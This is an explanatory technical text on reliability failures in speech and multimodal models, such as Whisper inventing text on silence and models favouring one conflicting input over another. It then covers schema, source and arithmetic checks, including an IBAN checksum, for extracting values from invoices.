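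A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues found fabrications in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, an early figure that is often repeated. The researchers transcribed more than 13,000 clips of speech, many from people with aphasia, a language disorder that causes long pauses. They judged 38% of the fabrications harmful, for example because the invented text included violence or a false claim of authority. The 1% figure comes from an older version of the service and recordings that were mostly speech, so it can't be used to estimate how often a current system will invent text when a line is silent. The study also found more fabrications in speech with long pauses, which fits the later studies well.

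Other speech recognisers also produce text from recordings that have no transcribable speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 difficult clips of machine hum, wind and other noise, some with speech too faint to make out. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, two recent recognisers from Chinese companies, each did so on 25.2% of the clips with no transcribable speech, and Fun-ASR did so on 29.3%.

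### The cost of keeping a recogniser quiet

Training the model on noise paired with empty transcripts reduces invented text, but the model may learn to write less in general without learning to tell speech from noise. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that a Malaysian group had trained partly on non-speech audio. It wrote words for 17% of the near-silent clips and 9% of the clips of other sounds. But it recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a sound or word was repeated. Missing repeated words would be a serious problem when a caller reads out an account number with three zeros in a row.

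The training on silence may not account for all of that loss. The test phrases were in 83 languages, and specialising in Malay had badly damaged the model's accuracy in most other languages. A related model also specialised in Malay recovered even fewer phrases, 31%, although it still wrote words for 70% of the music clips.

Zolkepli's own training runs are better evidence. He trained large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair differed only in whether the training data included 22,845 clips of synthetic voices saying phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". In the most aggressive pair, the model trained without these clips wrote words for only 7% of a set of real recordings with no voice, but it recovered just 29% of the spoken phrases. The model trained with the clips wrote words for 24% of the recordings and recovered 82% of the phrases. (The original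 model wrote words for nearly all of these recordings, largely because Zolkepli had collected them by looking for such failures.) Training on clips in which the phrases are actually spoken apparently helps a model learn when not to write them.

The version that Zolkepli judged best cut the rate of writing words on near-silence from 62% to 2.4% and recovered 83% of the phrases. Errors on read English rose from 3.5% to 4.1% of words, and the model still wrote words on 48% of the difficult recordings.

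Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala modified Whisper while it ran, without retraining it. They compared the decoder's internal vectors on noise clips that produced text with those on noise clips that didn't, found the directions in which the two groups differed most, and removed the vectors' components along those directions during transcription. They tested this both on every input and in a gated form that applies it only when Whisper already indicates there may be no speech. For comparison, they put a voice activity detector, a separate model that detects speech, in front of Whisper.

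| Method, with Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech clips given a transcript (%) | Real speech clips rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's no-speech filter alone | 47 | 0 to 0.04 |
| Separate voice detector | 5.2 | 0 |
| Internal change, gated | 4.1 | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| Internal change, always on | 0.85 | 10.5 to 11.5 |

The first column shows the average across the three noise collections, and the second shows results for two sets of audiobook recordings. The strongest suppression loses about one real utterance in nine or ten. The separate detector looks like the best option because it removed most of the invented text and rejected no speech. However, audiobook readers speak clearly into a good microphone, and a detector may well do worse with a quiet caller on a bad line. A list of banned phrases lowered the rate on UrbanSound8K only from 76.1% to 75.4%, and it would remove a real "thank you" along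 with an invented one.

Aparin and colleagues intervened in the encoder and cut large-v3's rate on their full set of non-speech clips from 87% to 27%. Errors on clean English speech rose from 2.1% to 3.7% of words, but on one Chinese test they rose from 9% to 60% of characters. A company that checked only its English calls would miss the increase in Chinese errors.

The trade-off may not be fixed. Xu and colleagues trained a recogniser to estimate how uncertain the sound itself is, partly by having it predict the pitch of the voice, which whispered speech lacks. It produced text for 4.5% of the noise clips and made fewer errors on whispered Mandarin than the other systems they tested. Nobody has yet shown that this carries over to ordinary phone audio. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping uncertain segments and flagging them for another transcription or for a person to listen to,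 so that wrongly rejecting a sentence delays an order instead of losing it.

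## Errors when image, audio and text disagree

Automated systems often give a model several inputs at once, such as an email and its attached invoice, or a recording of a call to a restaurant and the caller's earlier orders. The extra input usually helps. But sometimes two inputs contain incompatible information, which is called a modality conflict, and the model relies on the wrong one. Its answer then gives no sign that the inputs disagreed.

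### What counts as a conflict

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, define a conflict between a picture *V* and a text *T* in general terms as Info(*V*) ≠ Info(*T*). They then define three specific kinds of conflict, using Obj for the set of objects in an input, Attr for an object's attributes and Rel for the relationship between two objects.

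- Object conflict: Obj(*T*) ⊄ Obj(*V*). The text mentions something that isn't in the picture, such as a cat when there is only a dog.
- Attribute conflict: the objects in the text are all in the picture, but Attr(*O* in *T*) ≠ Attr(*O* in *V*). The text describes a red apple and the picture shows a green one.
- Relationship conflict: the objects match, but Rel(*O*₁, *O*₂ in *T*) ≠ Rel(*O*₁, *O*₂ in *V*). The text puts the cat on the table and the picture shows it on the floor.

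Taken literally, the general form would also count a picture that shows more than the text mentions as a conflict. The three specific kinds sensibly exclude this case, because an email rarely repeats everything on the attached invoice. An email conflicts with the invoice if it mentions a discount that isn't on the invoice (object), gives the total as €1,250 when the invoice shows €7,250 (attribute), or applies the discount to a different line item (relationship).

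A question can also cause an object conflict. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a surfing dog and the question "What color is the ball?" There is no ball, but a model may answer that it is green. Similarly, if a schema has a required "discount" field, a model may invent a discount for an invoice that has none.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, define conflict by what the model makes of each input. If *p*ᵥ(*y*) and *p*ₜ(*y*) are the model's probabilities for an answer *y* given only the picture or only the text, there is a conflict when

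argmax *p*ᵥ(*y*) ≠ argmax *p*ₜ(*y*)

that is, when the model's most probable answer differs between the two. The two definitions can come apart. If the page and the email both give €7,250 but the model misreads the page as €1,250, there is a conflict only under the second definition. If the page shows €7,250, the email says €1,250 and the model misreads the page as €1,250, there is a conflict only under the first. A program can apply only the second definition, because it has nothing but the model's readings to compare.

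### Failing to read and failing to weigh

A model that gives a wrong answer from two conflicting inputs may have misread the correct one, or may have read it correctly but relied on the other. To find out which, a tester can give the model each input separately. If it answers correctly each time but wrongly when the inputs are combined, it can read both but can't judge which to rely on.

Pan and colleagues paired each of 2,000 photographs with a passage that contradicts it on one point. In one example, the photograph shows a man running, but the passage describes him standing still with a clipboard.

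| Model | Correct from image alone (%) | Correct from text alone (%) | Both: follows image (%) | Both: follows text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.4 | 87.9 | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.4 | 87.3 | 32.7 | 55.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.8 | 87.1 | 33.5 | 54.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.5 | 85.8 | 30.1 | 56.8 |

Three of the four models followed the text more often than the image, a tendency known as text dominance. The prompt didn't specify which source to trust, so following the text didn't violate an instruction. But when the researchers added "Answer the question based on the image", Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the answer that matched the image only 61% of the time, compared with 85% without the text.

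Blurring the photographs made the shift much larger. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Blur | Correct from image alone (%) | Both: follows image (%) | Both: follows text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| Light | 84.1 | 40.0 | 49.3 |
| Medium | 77.4 | 14.1 | 74.0 |
| Heavy | 65.1 | 3.2 | 84.7 |

Under heavy blur, the model could still answer about two-thirds of the questions from the image, but it almost never did so when the text disagreed. Favoring the text is defensible if nothing else is known about the two sources, since the text is easier to read than a blurred image. But it is dangerous for an accounts office, because if the scan is poor, the model may return the amount in the email instead of the amount on the invoice, and the payment program won't detect the error.

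Ideally, a model would give each source a weight that matches its reliability. When two sources estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent and bell-shaped, with typical sizes σ(image) and σ(text), the best weight for the image is

*w* = (1/σ(image)²) / (1/σ(image)² + 1/σ(text)²)

If the image is typically off by 1 mm and the text by 2 mm, the image should get a weight of 0.8 when the two estimates are combined. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested six VLMs against this kind of ideal weighting. The models had to estimate a marker's position on a ruled line from a noisy picture and a sentence that gave a range. The picture and the sentence disagreed slightly.

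All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but the weight rose only 11% to 82% as steeply as it should have, measured against an ideal that treats every position in the stated range as equally likely. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range, so a model with an average image weight of 0.3 may be copying the text most of the time and reading the picture the rest of the time. For payments, choosing one source is better than blending them, since the average of €1,250 and €7,250 is on neither document. But a model that chooses may take the amount from the scan for one invoice and from the email for the next.

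### Different models favour different inputs

When an image and its caption disagree, which one a model favors can depend on the model and the data. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four models what was in the picture or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did much worse when asked about the caption, because they tended to report the picture instead. Qwen2.5-VL had the opposite problem on two sets of small pictures and was fairly balanced on the other three.

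Models can differ sharply in which source they follow, even on a very simple task. One of the benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used pairs a picture of a coloured shape with a caption that gives the wrong colour. LLaVA-OneVision followed the picture 98% of the time, Qwen3-VL 93%, InternVL3 37% and Qwen2.5-VL 7%. When the prompt told the models to think step by step, Qwen3-VL fell from 93% to 38% and Qwen2.5-VL rose from 7% to 79%. A firm that upgrades from one version of Qwen to the next, or changes a line in its prompt, could therefore unknowingly switch which source its system follows.

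### Speech against text

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested what models do when a transcript contradicts a recording. Each of the 57,602 test items has a short recording of someone reading a sentence in one of eight languages, and a transcript with one element changed, such as "five cats" for "three cats". The model has to choose between the two versions. The prompt says that the transcript may be incorrect and that the model should answer from what it hears. The measure is

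text dominance ratio = followed text / (followed text + followed audio)

| Model | Correct from audio alone (%) | Text dominance ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 23.2 |
| Ultravox | 82.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9 | 63.2 |

Here the prompt does tell the models which source to trust, so following the text is an error. Gemini made this error about six times as often as it misunderstood a recording that came without a transcript.

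These models are evidently much better at comparing two texts than at comparing a text with a recording. To test whether they find it hard to reject a false text whatever it contradicts, Billa replaced each recording with a transcript by the speech recogniser Whisper and kept the warnings about reliability. Gemini then followed the false text only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. This comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out the 7% of items on which Whisper got the key word wrong. But even if the models had followed the false text on all of those items in the original test, Gemini would still have followed it on about 11% of the remaining items and GPT-4o on about 18%.

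Gemini also followed the false text more often on Chinese items (32%) than on English ones (8%), although it performed almost equally well in both languages when given only the audio.

Billa also tried different warnings with Gemini, in English and Japanese. The rate was 19% with the standard warning, 7.9% when the model was told to ignore the transcript completely, and 3.8% when it was told that the transcript was deliberately corrupted. Such a warning works well in a test where the text is always wrong, but in practice the text is usually right, and a model told to distrust it may lose useful help when the phone line is bad.

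Asking Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering raised the rate to 33%. Billa takes this as a sign that transcribing makes the model rely more on text. But the standard response format had no field for a transcription and put the answer first, so the model may not have written one. The comparison with Whisper's transcripts suggests that transcribing the audio in a separate step would work well, and this result doesn't show otherwise.

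The models are old by now, particularly the two commercial ones, and current models may have much lower rates.

### How much of it is input order

In Billa's prompts, the transcript always comes after the recording and just before the question. Some of the apparent text dominance could therefore be a tendency to follow whatever comes last. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, isolated this effect by changing only the order of the two sources. Each prompt has an instruction *I* to answer from the attachment, the attachment *P* (an image or recording), a contradictory text *T* and a question *q*, in one of two orders:

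(*I*, *P*, *T*, *q*) or (*I*, *T*, *P*, *q*)

The order effect is the share of answers that follow the attachment when it comes last, minus the share when it comes first. The researchers tested three vision models and three speech models on two datasets each, with 240 items per dataset. The models were right 88% to 99% of the time when given only the attachment. The order effect was between 10 and 28 percentage points in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. When an unrelated text replaced the contradictory one, changing the order usually made little difference, so the effect depends mostly on the conflict between text and attachment.

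Input order explained nearly all of the text dominance in one test but less than a third of it in another. On a set of photographs, Idefics3 followed the image 67% of the time when the image came first and 95% when it came last, which is nearly as often as with no text at all. On a set of spoken commands, Qwen2-Audio followed the recording 6% of the time when the recording came first and 31% when it came last, compared with 89% when it was given the recording alone.

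*Words or Vision*, a 2025 study by Deng and colleagues, reported that more answers followed the text when the image came last. Li and colleagues got the same result with the study's prompts, but noticed that the task instructions moved along with the text. On 807 examples with the original layout, putting the image last reduced the share of answers that followed the image by 28.6 percentage points. When they kept the wording but fixed the instructions at the start, putting the image last raised that share by 9.5 points.

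These are small open models, but order can matter in larger ones too. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 models on questions that each model could answer consistently from memory. They added a text passage that supported a second answer and an image of a printed passage that supported a third. This setup resembles a scanned invoice with an email more closely than a photograph with a caption does. Their score ranges from −100 (the model follows only the text) to +100 (it follows only the image) and excludes answers that match neither. The table shows the scores of four of the models on ConflictQA, one of the two datasets.

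| Model | Image first, text last | Text first, image last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | +74 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 |

A score of +63 means GPT-5.4 followed the image about four and a half times as often as the text. When the image came first, the model followed both about equally. Changing the order reversed the preferred source for eight of the 13 models on this dataset and six on the other. On the other dataset, where the two passages differed only in the answer, the commercial models had much smaller scores, between +4 and +19 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

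Even the way software prepares the image can affect the result. In a simpler test with one passage, given either as text or as an image, Lee and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL-7B process images the way LLaVA does. Its score fell from +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. So a measurement of "text dominance" for one model and setup may not apply to another.

### Models that answer and models that act

According to Xie and Alanwar, when models that answer questions neglect an input, it is usually the image or the voice, while models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements tend to neglect the instruction. VoxParadox, a benchmark they review, uses clips in which the voice contradicts the words, such as a young voice saying "I am an elderly adult". Twelve models gave the answer that matched the voice on only 6% to 31% of the clips and the answer that matched the words on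 64%.

The proposed explanation for these errors in both question answering and robotics is that training rewards a model for producing the right output, so the model learns to rely on whichever input best predicts that output. In question answering, the text alone is often enough to predict the answer. In robot training, the arrangement of objects on the table often reveals the task, so the model can succeed while ignoring the instruction.

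Xie and Alanwar replaced the instructions given to a robot model called OpenVLA-OFT with instructions for other tasks that were possible in the same scene. In one set of tasks, the same scene could be used for ten goals, so only the instruction identified the task. The model carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In another set, each task had its own arrangement of objects, and the model carried out the new instruction at most 1% of the time. It did the scene's usual task at least 97% of the time. It also did the usual task when the instruction was gibberish.

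A second robot model, π₀.₅, also followed the new instruction 97% of the time in the first set. In the second set, it followed the new instruction 28% of the time, did the usual task 30% of the time, and completed neither in the remaining 42%. How much a model ignores a redundant instruction therefore depends on how it was trained.

Xie and Alanwar also tried to create the problem on purpose. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on images with a coloured square in the corner that identified the task, which should have made the instruction unnecessary. But the model still followed a conflicting instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a version trained without squares. They think the model could already use instructions, so it didn't need to learn what the squares meant. Which input a model uses therefore depends on what it has learned before as well as on predictability.

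The same thing could happen with business documents. If every email in a firm's training data repeats the invoice total, a model can learn to take the total from the email. On similar data it will be as accurate as a model that reads the invoice, and the firm will find out only when an email and an invoice give different totals.

### Sound against picture

A model can report a sound that isn't there because the video shows an object that usually makes one. It can also report an object that isn't in the picture because the audio contains a sound associated with it. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for both errors. It tests whether models can tell when a visible object is silent and when an audible object is out of view. About half of its 2,136 videos have a soundtrack from a different video.

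The six models in the original test did badly. The best, PandaGPT, correctly answered 61% of the questions about sounds and 59% of those about visible objects, when guessing would give 50%. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to almost every question. Some models improved when they received only the relevant input. OneLLM, for example, went from 54% to 77% on visible objects and from 44% to 60% on sounds, which suggests that the other input was misleading it.

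Kim and colleagues improved the link between Video-LLaMA's audio encoder and its language model, then fine-tuned it on about 88,000 questions of the same kind. These changes raised its accuracy from 50% to 84% on visible objects and to 77% on sounds. It still did slightly better with a single input, at 85% and 81%.

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, examined the internals of a newer model, Qwen2.5-Omni, to find where it loses audio information. They used 500 video clips, half of them with the wrong soundtrack. One clip shows a helicopter over a city, but its soundtrack has a crying baby and a child talking. Asked what could be heard, the model described the sound of the helicopter as "clear and distinct". Another language model scored Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of sounds at 60% on the ordinary clips and 23% on the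 mismatched ones.

The model still contained information about the sound. When the researchers converted the vectors at the audio positions into the words they most resembled, those words covered about 61% of the sounds on the mismatched clips. (The two percentages measure slightly different things, so the gap is only a rough guide.) When the researchers then blocked the answer from drawing on the picture in the model's last layers, the descriptions of sounds became about as good as on ordinary clips. This is strong evidence that the picture was suppressing the information about the sound.

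The error went mostly one way in this model, since a mismatched soundtrack didn't make its descriptions of the picture worse. Training may be the cause. When the model described a sound, 85% of its words were among the three most likely choices of a related model that was given only the picture.

Ordinary videos can hide this problem. On the clips with the right soundtrack, blocking the audio lowered the score for sounds by only about 10%, because the model could guess most sounds from the picture. A monitoring system that passes a test on such videos might still miss the sound of glass breaking off camera.

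### Detecting and repairing the problem inside the model

It would help if models at least reported that their inputs disagree. Hua and colleagues found that the information needed for this exists inside the model. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal vectors of four VLMs. The probes could recover what the picture showed and what the caption said, and by the last layers they could distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones almost perfectly. But the models may not use this information when they answer. In AVHBench, the fine-tuned Video-LLaMA got much better at identifying sounds and objects, but it was right only 56% of the time when asked whether a soundtrack matched its video.

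Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to make VLMs point out conflicts between a question and a picture, for example by answering that the picture contains no ball: a prompt that tells the model to check whether the picture contains what the question mentions, fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for answers that agreed with the reference and −1 for those that didn't. Reinforcement learning reduced hallucination the most but was less stable than fine-tuning, and they had to limit it to 1,000 examples because longer training made the model collapse.

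Other repairs try to make the model follow a chosen source. Pan and colleagues looked for the attention heads (the parts of the model that control how much each token draws on the others) that most influence which source the model follows. They needed only ten examples to pick 30 heads out of more than 1,000. While the model runs, their method raises these heads' attention to the trusted input and lowers it to the other. This raised the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that followed the image from 47% to 80%. But the model got 85% when given only the image, so leaving out the text would have worked better. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that using only the trusted input is potentially a strong alternative. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers generally don't give their customers.

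Other results are mixed. Lee and colleagues added a prompt telling models to consider both sources. This made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more balanced, but it moved GPT-5.4's score from +2 to +71 when the image came first. Fine-tuning on conflicting examples reduced the Qwen model's preference for an image that came last from +74 to +52, but hardly changed its preference for text that came last. Two other methods mostly pushed the model towards text.

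Billa fine-tuned the language-model part of Ultravox, which cut its text dominance ratio from 49% to 26% on kinds of changes that weren't in the training data. However, the model's accuracy from audio alone fell from 80% to 56%. Fine-tuning the part that connects the audio to the language model raised the ratio to 76%.

### Reading each input separately

A pipeline can avoid much of the problem by never giving the model both inputs at once. The model reads the scan in one call and the email in another, filling in the same fields each time, so the email can't affect how it reads the scan. Ordinary software then puts the values in a standard format and compares them. If both inputs give a total and the totals differ, the pipeline stops the payment.

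Li and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which is to reorder the inputs, ask again, and look into any answer that changes. This catches order effects but misses models that follow the same source in both orders. On the spoken commands, Qwen2-Audio followed the recording 6% of the time in one order and 31% in the other. Even if no command was in both groups, the model followed the text in both orders on at least 63% of the commands, and the check would not have flagged those.

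Reading the inputs separately takes an extra call for each one, and it stops some cases in which the inputs agree, because the model has misread one of them. Pan and colleagues used a form of this comparison to decide when to apply their steering method. They compared the probabilities of Qwen3-VL-8B's most likely first words given the image alone and the text alone. This flagged 83% of conflicting pairs but also 26% of agreeing ones. They chose the threshold on the same 200 pairs of examples, so results on new data might be worse.

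That false alarm rate is about what one would expect if image and text errors are independent. If the model reads the image correctly in 85.4% of cases and the text in 87.9%, both readings are right in only 0.854 × 0.879 ≈ 75% of cases. But both are wrong in less than 2% of cases, and the check misses those only if both readings give the same wrong answer.

Invoice totals are easier to read, so they should cause fewer false alarms. The firm in the earlier example has 20,000 invoices a month and one misread total in 200. If an email repeats each total and is misread just as often, about 200 payments a month would stop because of misreadings, plus any where the two totals really differ. Very few wrong totals would get through, provided the errors are independent. The comparison can't help when the email doesn't mention the total, or when the email and the invoice both contain the same false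 bank account.

The firm also has to decide what happens after a conflict stops an action. It could send every conflict to a person, or set a rule for each field, such as taking the total from the invoice and the delivery date from the email. A rule costs less than human review, but it will give the wrong value whenever the chosen source contains the mistake.

Reading each input separately works badly when one is needed to interpret the other. Suppose the email says "Please pay only the items circled in red". The scan gives the full total and the email gives none, so the comparison finds no conflict and the firm pays too much. A caller who orders "the same as last time, but without onions" can't be understood without the earlier order, and a speech recogniser may need the menu to make out the name of an unusual dish.

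Having a model read each input separately can also lower accuracy when the inputs agree. In tests by Pan and colleagues, four models got 94% to 96% of answers right when given a photograph and a matching passage, compared with 83% to 87% when given the photograph alone. This difference overstates the usual benefit of reading inputs together, because the matching passage contained the answer.

One compromise is to read the inputs separately first and combine them only when one refers to the other. For the circled items, the model could read both inputs together to choose which lines to pay. The amounts would still come from the reading of the scan alone, and ordinary software would add them up. The model could still choose the wrong lines, but it couldn't replace an amount on the invoice with one from the email.

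## Checking form, source text and arithmetic

Once a model has turned an invoice into a record, ordinary software can check the record before any payment goes out. The checks that take the least work use only the record and the page it came from. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) applies three of these in turn to receipts. The output has to fit the schema, every extracted value has to appear in the text that OCR found on the page, and the amounts have to add up. The paper uses these checks to select good training data, but a payment system could use them to decide which records to act on.

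The examples below use an invented invoice from an Austrian stationery supplier:

| Printed on the page | Field in the record |
|---|---|
| Paper 120.00; Toner 80.00 | Line items |
| Subtotal 200.00 | Net |
| VAT 20%: 40.00 | Tax |
| Total due 240.00 | Gross |
| Invoice date 3 March 2026 | Issue date |
| Printed 5 March 2026 | None |
| IBAN AT61 1904 3002 3457 3201 | Account |

### The output fits the schema

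A form check parses the output and compares it with the schema. It can require that the gross amount is present and is a number, that the date has a set format, and that the currency is on a list. A record for this invoice with the right fields but every amount wrong still passes, because the check doesn't compare the amounts with the invoice.

Constrained decoding enforces most of this while the model writes. At each step *t*, the model has a probability *p*ₜ(*v*) for every token *v*. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the rule that replaces these probabilities with new ones:

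*q*ₜ(*v*) = *p*ₜ(*v*) / *Z*ₜ if the schema allows *v* at this point, and 0 otherwise

*Z*ₜ is the sum of *p*ₜ over all the allowed tokens, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the company's model at the time scored 93% on its test of complicated schemas with training alone, and 100% with the constraint added.

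The formula also shows why valid form is not evidence of truth. Suppose the total on the scan is 240.00 but blurred, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "illegible", 0.3 to 240.00 and 0.1 to 210.00 (treating each answer as a single token). The schema allows only a number, so *Z* is 0.4 and the new probabilities are 0.75 for 240.00 and 0.25 for 210.00. The image is no clearer, but the chance of a wrong amount has risen from 10% to 25%. This may partly explain why accuracy can fall even when the provider accepts the schema and the output is valid, as *ExtractBench* reports. A constrained model has to fill in a section it has trouble with, even if it would have skipped that section when writing freely.

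Several tests have measured how much the constraint improves the content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without the constraint, four models produced some invalid output. With it, all their output was valid. The constraint also corrected some values, as two models that had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", gave the right number when they had to write one.

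The constraint didn't correct a model's misunderstanding of a task. One task called for a web search and an email, but the smallest model requested only the search. Adding the constraint didn't change this, because the schema accepted a list with one item. Another model wrote the email, but the body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same limit in function calls. The constraint changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points for two models whose calls were already valid. It raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls by 15.5 points but its share of correct calls by only 5.5.

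Larger models make even fewer format errors for the constraint to fix. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on filling in records from ordinary text and from transcripts of scanned pages and meetings, so the models didn't have to read images or listen to recordings. On ordinary text, GPT-5.4's output fit the schema 99.97% of the time, but only about 49% of its records had every value right. In one error from a meeting, a target market of "15 to 35 years" became "25 to 35", which no schema would reject.

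The best model got 83% of individual values right on ordinary text, 67% on pages and 24% on meetings. The scoring is harsh, since "USA" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "United States", and correct items count as wrong if they are in a different order. In a test of three models on the meetings, having the provider enforce the schema changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

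The wording of a schema can also help with accuracy. The model writes each field's name before its value, so the value depends partly on the name. The name "total_due_including_tax" is harder to misread than "total", which could mean the subtotal or the amount due. Jin and colleagues define the amounts in their prompt (for example, net means the subtotal before tax) because models commonly confuse net, gross and amount due.

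A form check is still worth running after constrained decoding, because OpenAI warns that output can fail to match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing. The check adds almost no overhead and stops an incomplete record from going any further.

### Each value appears in the source text

A source check searches the OCR text for each extracted value. Hemmer and colleagues require an exact, continuous match. If a model invents a total of €1,310 and "1,310" does not appear in the OCR text, the check rejects the record.

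Whether the check can also catch misread digits depends on whether the model works from the image or the OCR text. If the model works only from the image, the OCR text is a second reading, and the check can catch a misread digit whenever the two readings differ. If the model works from the OCR text, it will usually copy any OCR mistakes, which then pass the check because they match that text. Both models that Hemmer and colleagues tested received the OCR text, and one received nothing else, so the check in their system mainly catches invented values.

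An exact search also ignores what a value means. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a system from the software company FlowX.AI that adds a search near labels such as "Total:". A worked example in the paper combines four signals, each between 0 and 1, into a score for an extracted amount:

score = 0.30 × exact match + 0.40 × found beside the right label + 0.15 × valid format + 0.15 × plausible size

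On the stationery invoice, the correct gross of 240.00 scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and returns 204.00, only the format and size are right, so the score is 0.30. If it returns the subtotal of 200.00, the value is on the page but beside the wrong label, so the score is 0.60. The label search needs care because a simple search for "total" also finds "Subtotal", which would raise the score for this wrong answer to 1.00.

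The system also uses fuzzy matching, which accepts a value that is similar to something on the page. This is useful for names and addresses, where OCR may drop a comma or split a word. It is a bad idea for amounts, because a wrong amount can look very similar to the right one. Five of the six characters in 204.00 match 240.00 in order, so a common similarity measure scores the pair 0.83 out of 1. For amounts and account numbers, it is safer to convert both sides to a standard format and then require an exact match.

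Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of their matching method on 2,700 answers written by older language models, in which human annotators had marked unsupported claims. Given one answer with such a claim and one without, the matching score ranked them correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the threshold they chose, the method flagged about 71% of all answers, and 41.5% of the flagged answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 35% of all answers. A language model used as a judge ranked pairs correctly about 84% of the time, and averaging its score with the matching score did not improve the ranking.

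These figures provide little evidence of how well the matching would work on invoices. The answers were prose, in which a true statement often uses different words from its source, whereas an invoice amount is usually a short string that a model should copy. The matching did somewhat better, at 67%, when the answers described a structured record. That would be a weak signal in a payment system, although the paper calls it strong.

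### The values obey the domain rules

A domain rule is a relation that must hold among fields. On the stationery invoice, the line items should add up to the net, the net and the tax should add up to the gross, and 20% of the net should equal the tax:

120.00 + 80.00 = 200.00
200.00 + 40.00 = 240.00
0.20 × 200.00 = 40.00

Hemmer and colleagues' schema for such rules has 53 fields, almost all of them amounts, at three levels: the whole document, its line items, and parts of line items. They also require at least one line item, a net or gross total, and a tax rate between 0 and 1.

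Such rules work because some facts appear on an invoice more than once. The gross is printed at the bottom, and it can also be calculated from the lines and the tax. But nothing else on the page confirms the date. Four errors on the stationery invoice show the difference. In this example, we assume that the OCR misread the gross and one account digit, and that the model copied both mistakes.

| Error | Form check | Source check | Domain rules |
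|---|---|---|---|
| Gross misread as 210.00 | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Subtotal of 200.00 returned as gross | Passes | Passes | Caught only if the tax was extracted |
| Print date returned as issue date | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One wrong digit in the account | Passes | Passes | Caught by a checksum |

The misread gross fails because 200.00 + 40.00 is not 210.00. The other two sums still hold, which suggests that the gross is the wrong figure. A person needs to check the page before the software changes the gross to 240.00, because the supplier may really have printed 210.00, perhaps to reflect a discount that the record leaves out.

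When the model returns the subtotal as the gross, the record fails the rule because 200.00 + 40.00 does not equal 200.00. But if the model also left the tax field empty, the rule doesn't run because it has no tax amount to add. Software that fills in missing values could make this worse by calculating a tax of 0.00 from the equal net and gross. The record would then look complete and consistent, and the firm would underpay by €40.

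None of the checks catches the error of recording the print date, 5 March, as the invoice date. It is a valid date, it appears on the page, and no sum involves it. If payment is due 30 days after the invoice date, the firm will pay two days late. If the page also gave the due date, a rule could catch the error by checking whether the due date is 30 days after the recorded invoice date.

The account number has a safeguard of its own. An IBAN, or international bank account number, contains two check digits, here the 61 after the country code. The bank chooses them so that the whole number passes this test:

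1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives 1904300234573201AT61.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. A becomes 10 and T becomes 29, which gives 1904300234573201102961.
3. Divide by 97. The remainder must be 1.

The division is easier to do in pieces, with each remainder placed in front of the next piece. The first nine digits, 190430023, leave a remainder of 11. Putting 11 in front of the next seven digits gives 114573201, which leaves 2. Putting 2 in front of the last six gives 2102961, which leaves 1, so the IBAN is valid.

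If the OCR reads the 7 as a 1, the account ends in 3451 3201. The first piece still leaves a remainder of 11. The second piece is now 114513201, which leaves 45, and the third is 45102961, which leaves 95. The software rejects the number because the final remainder isn't 1.

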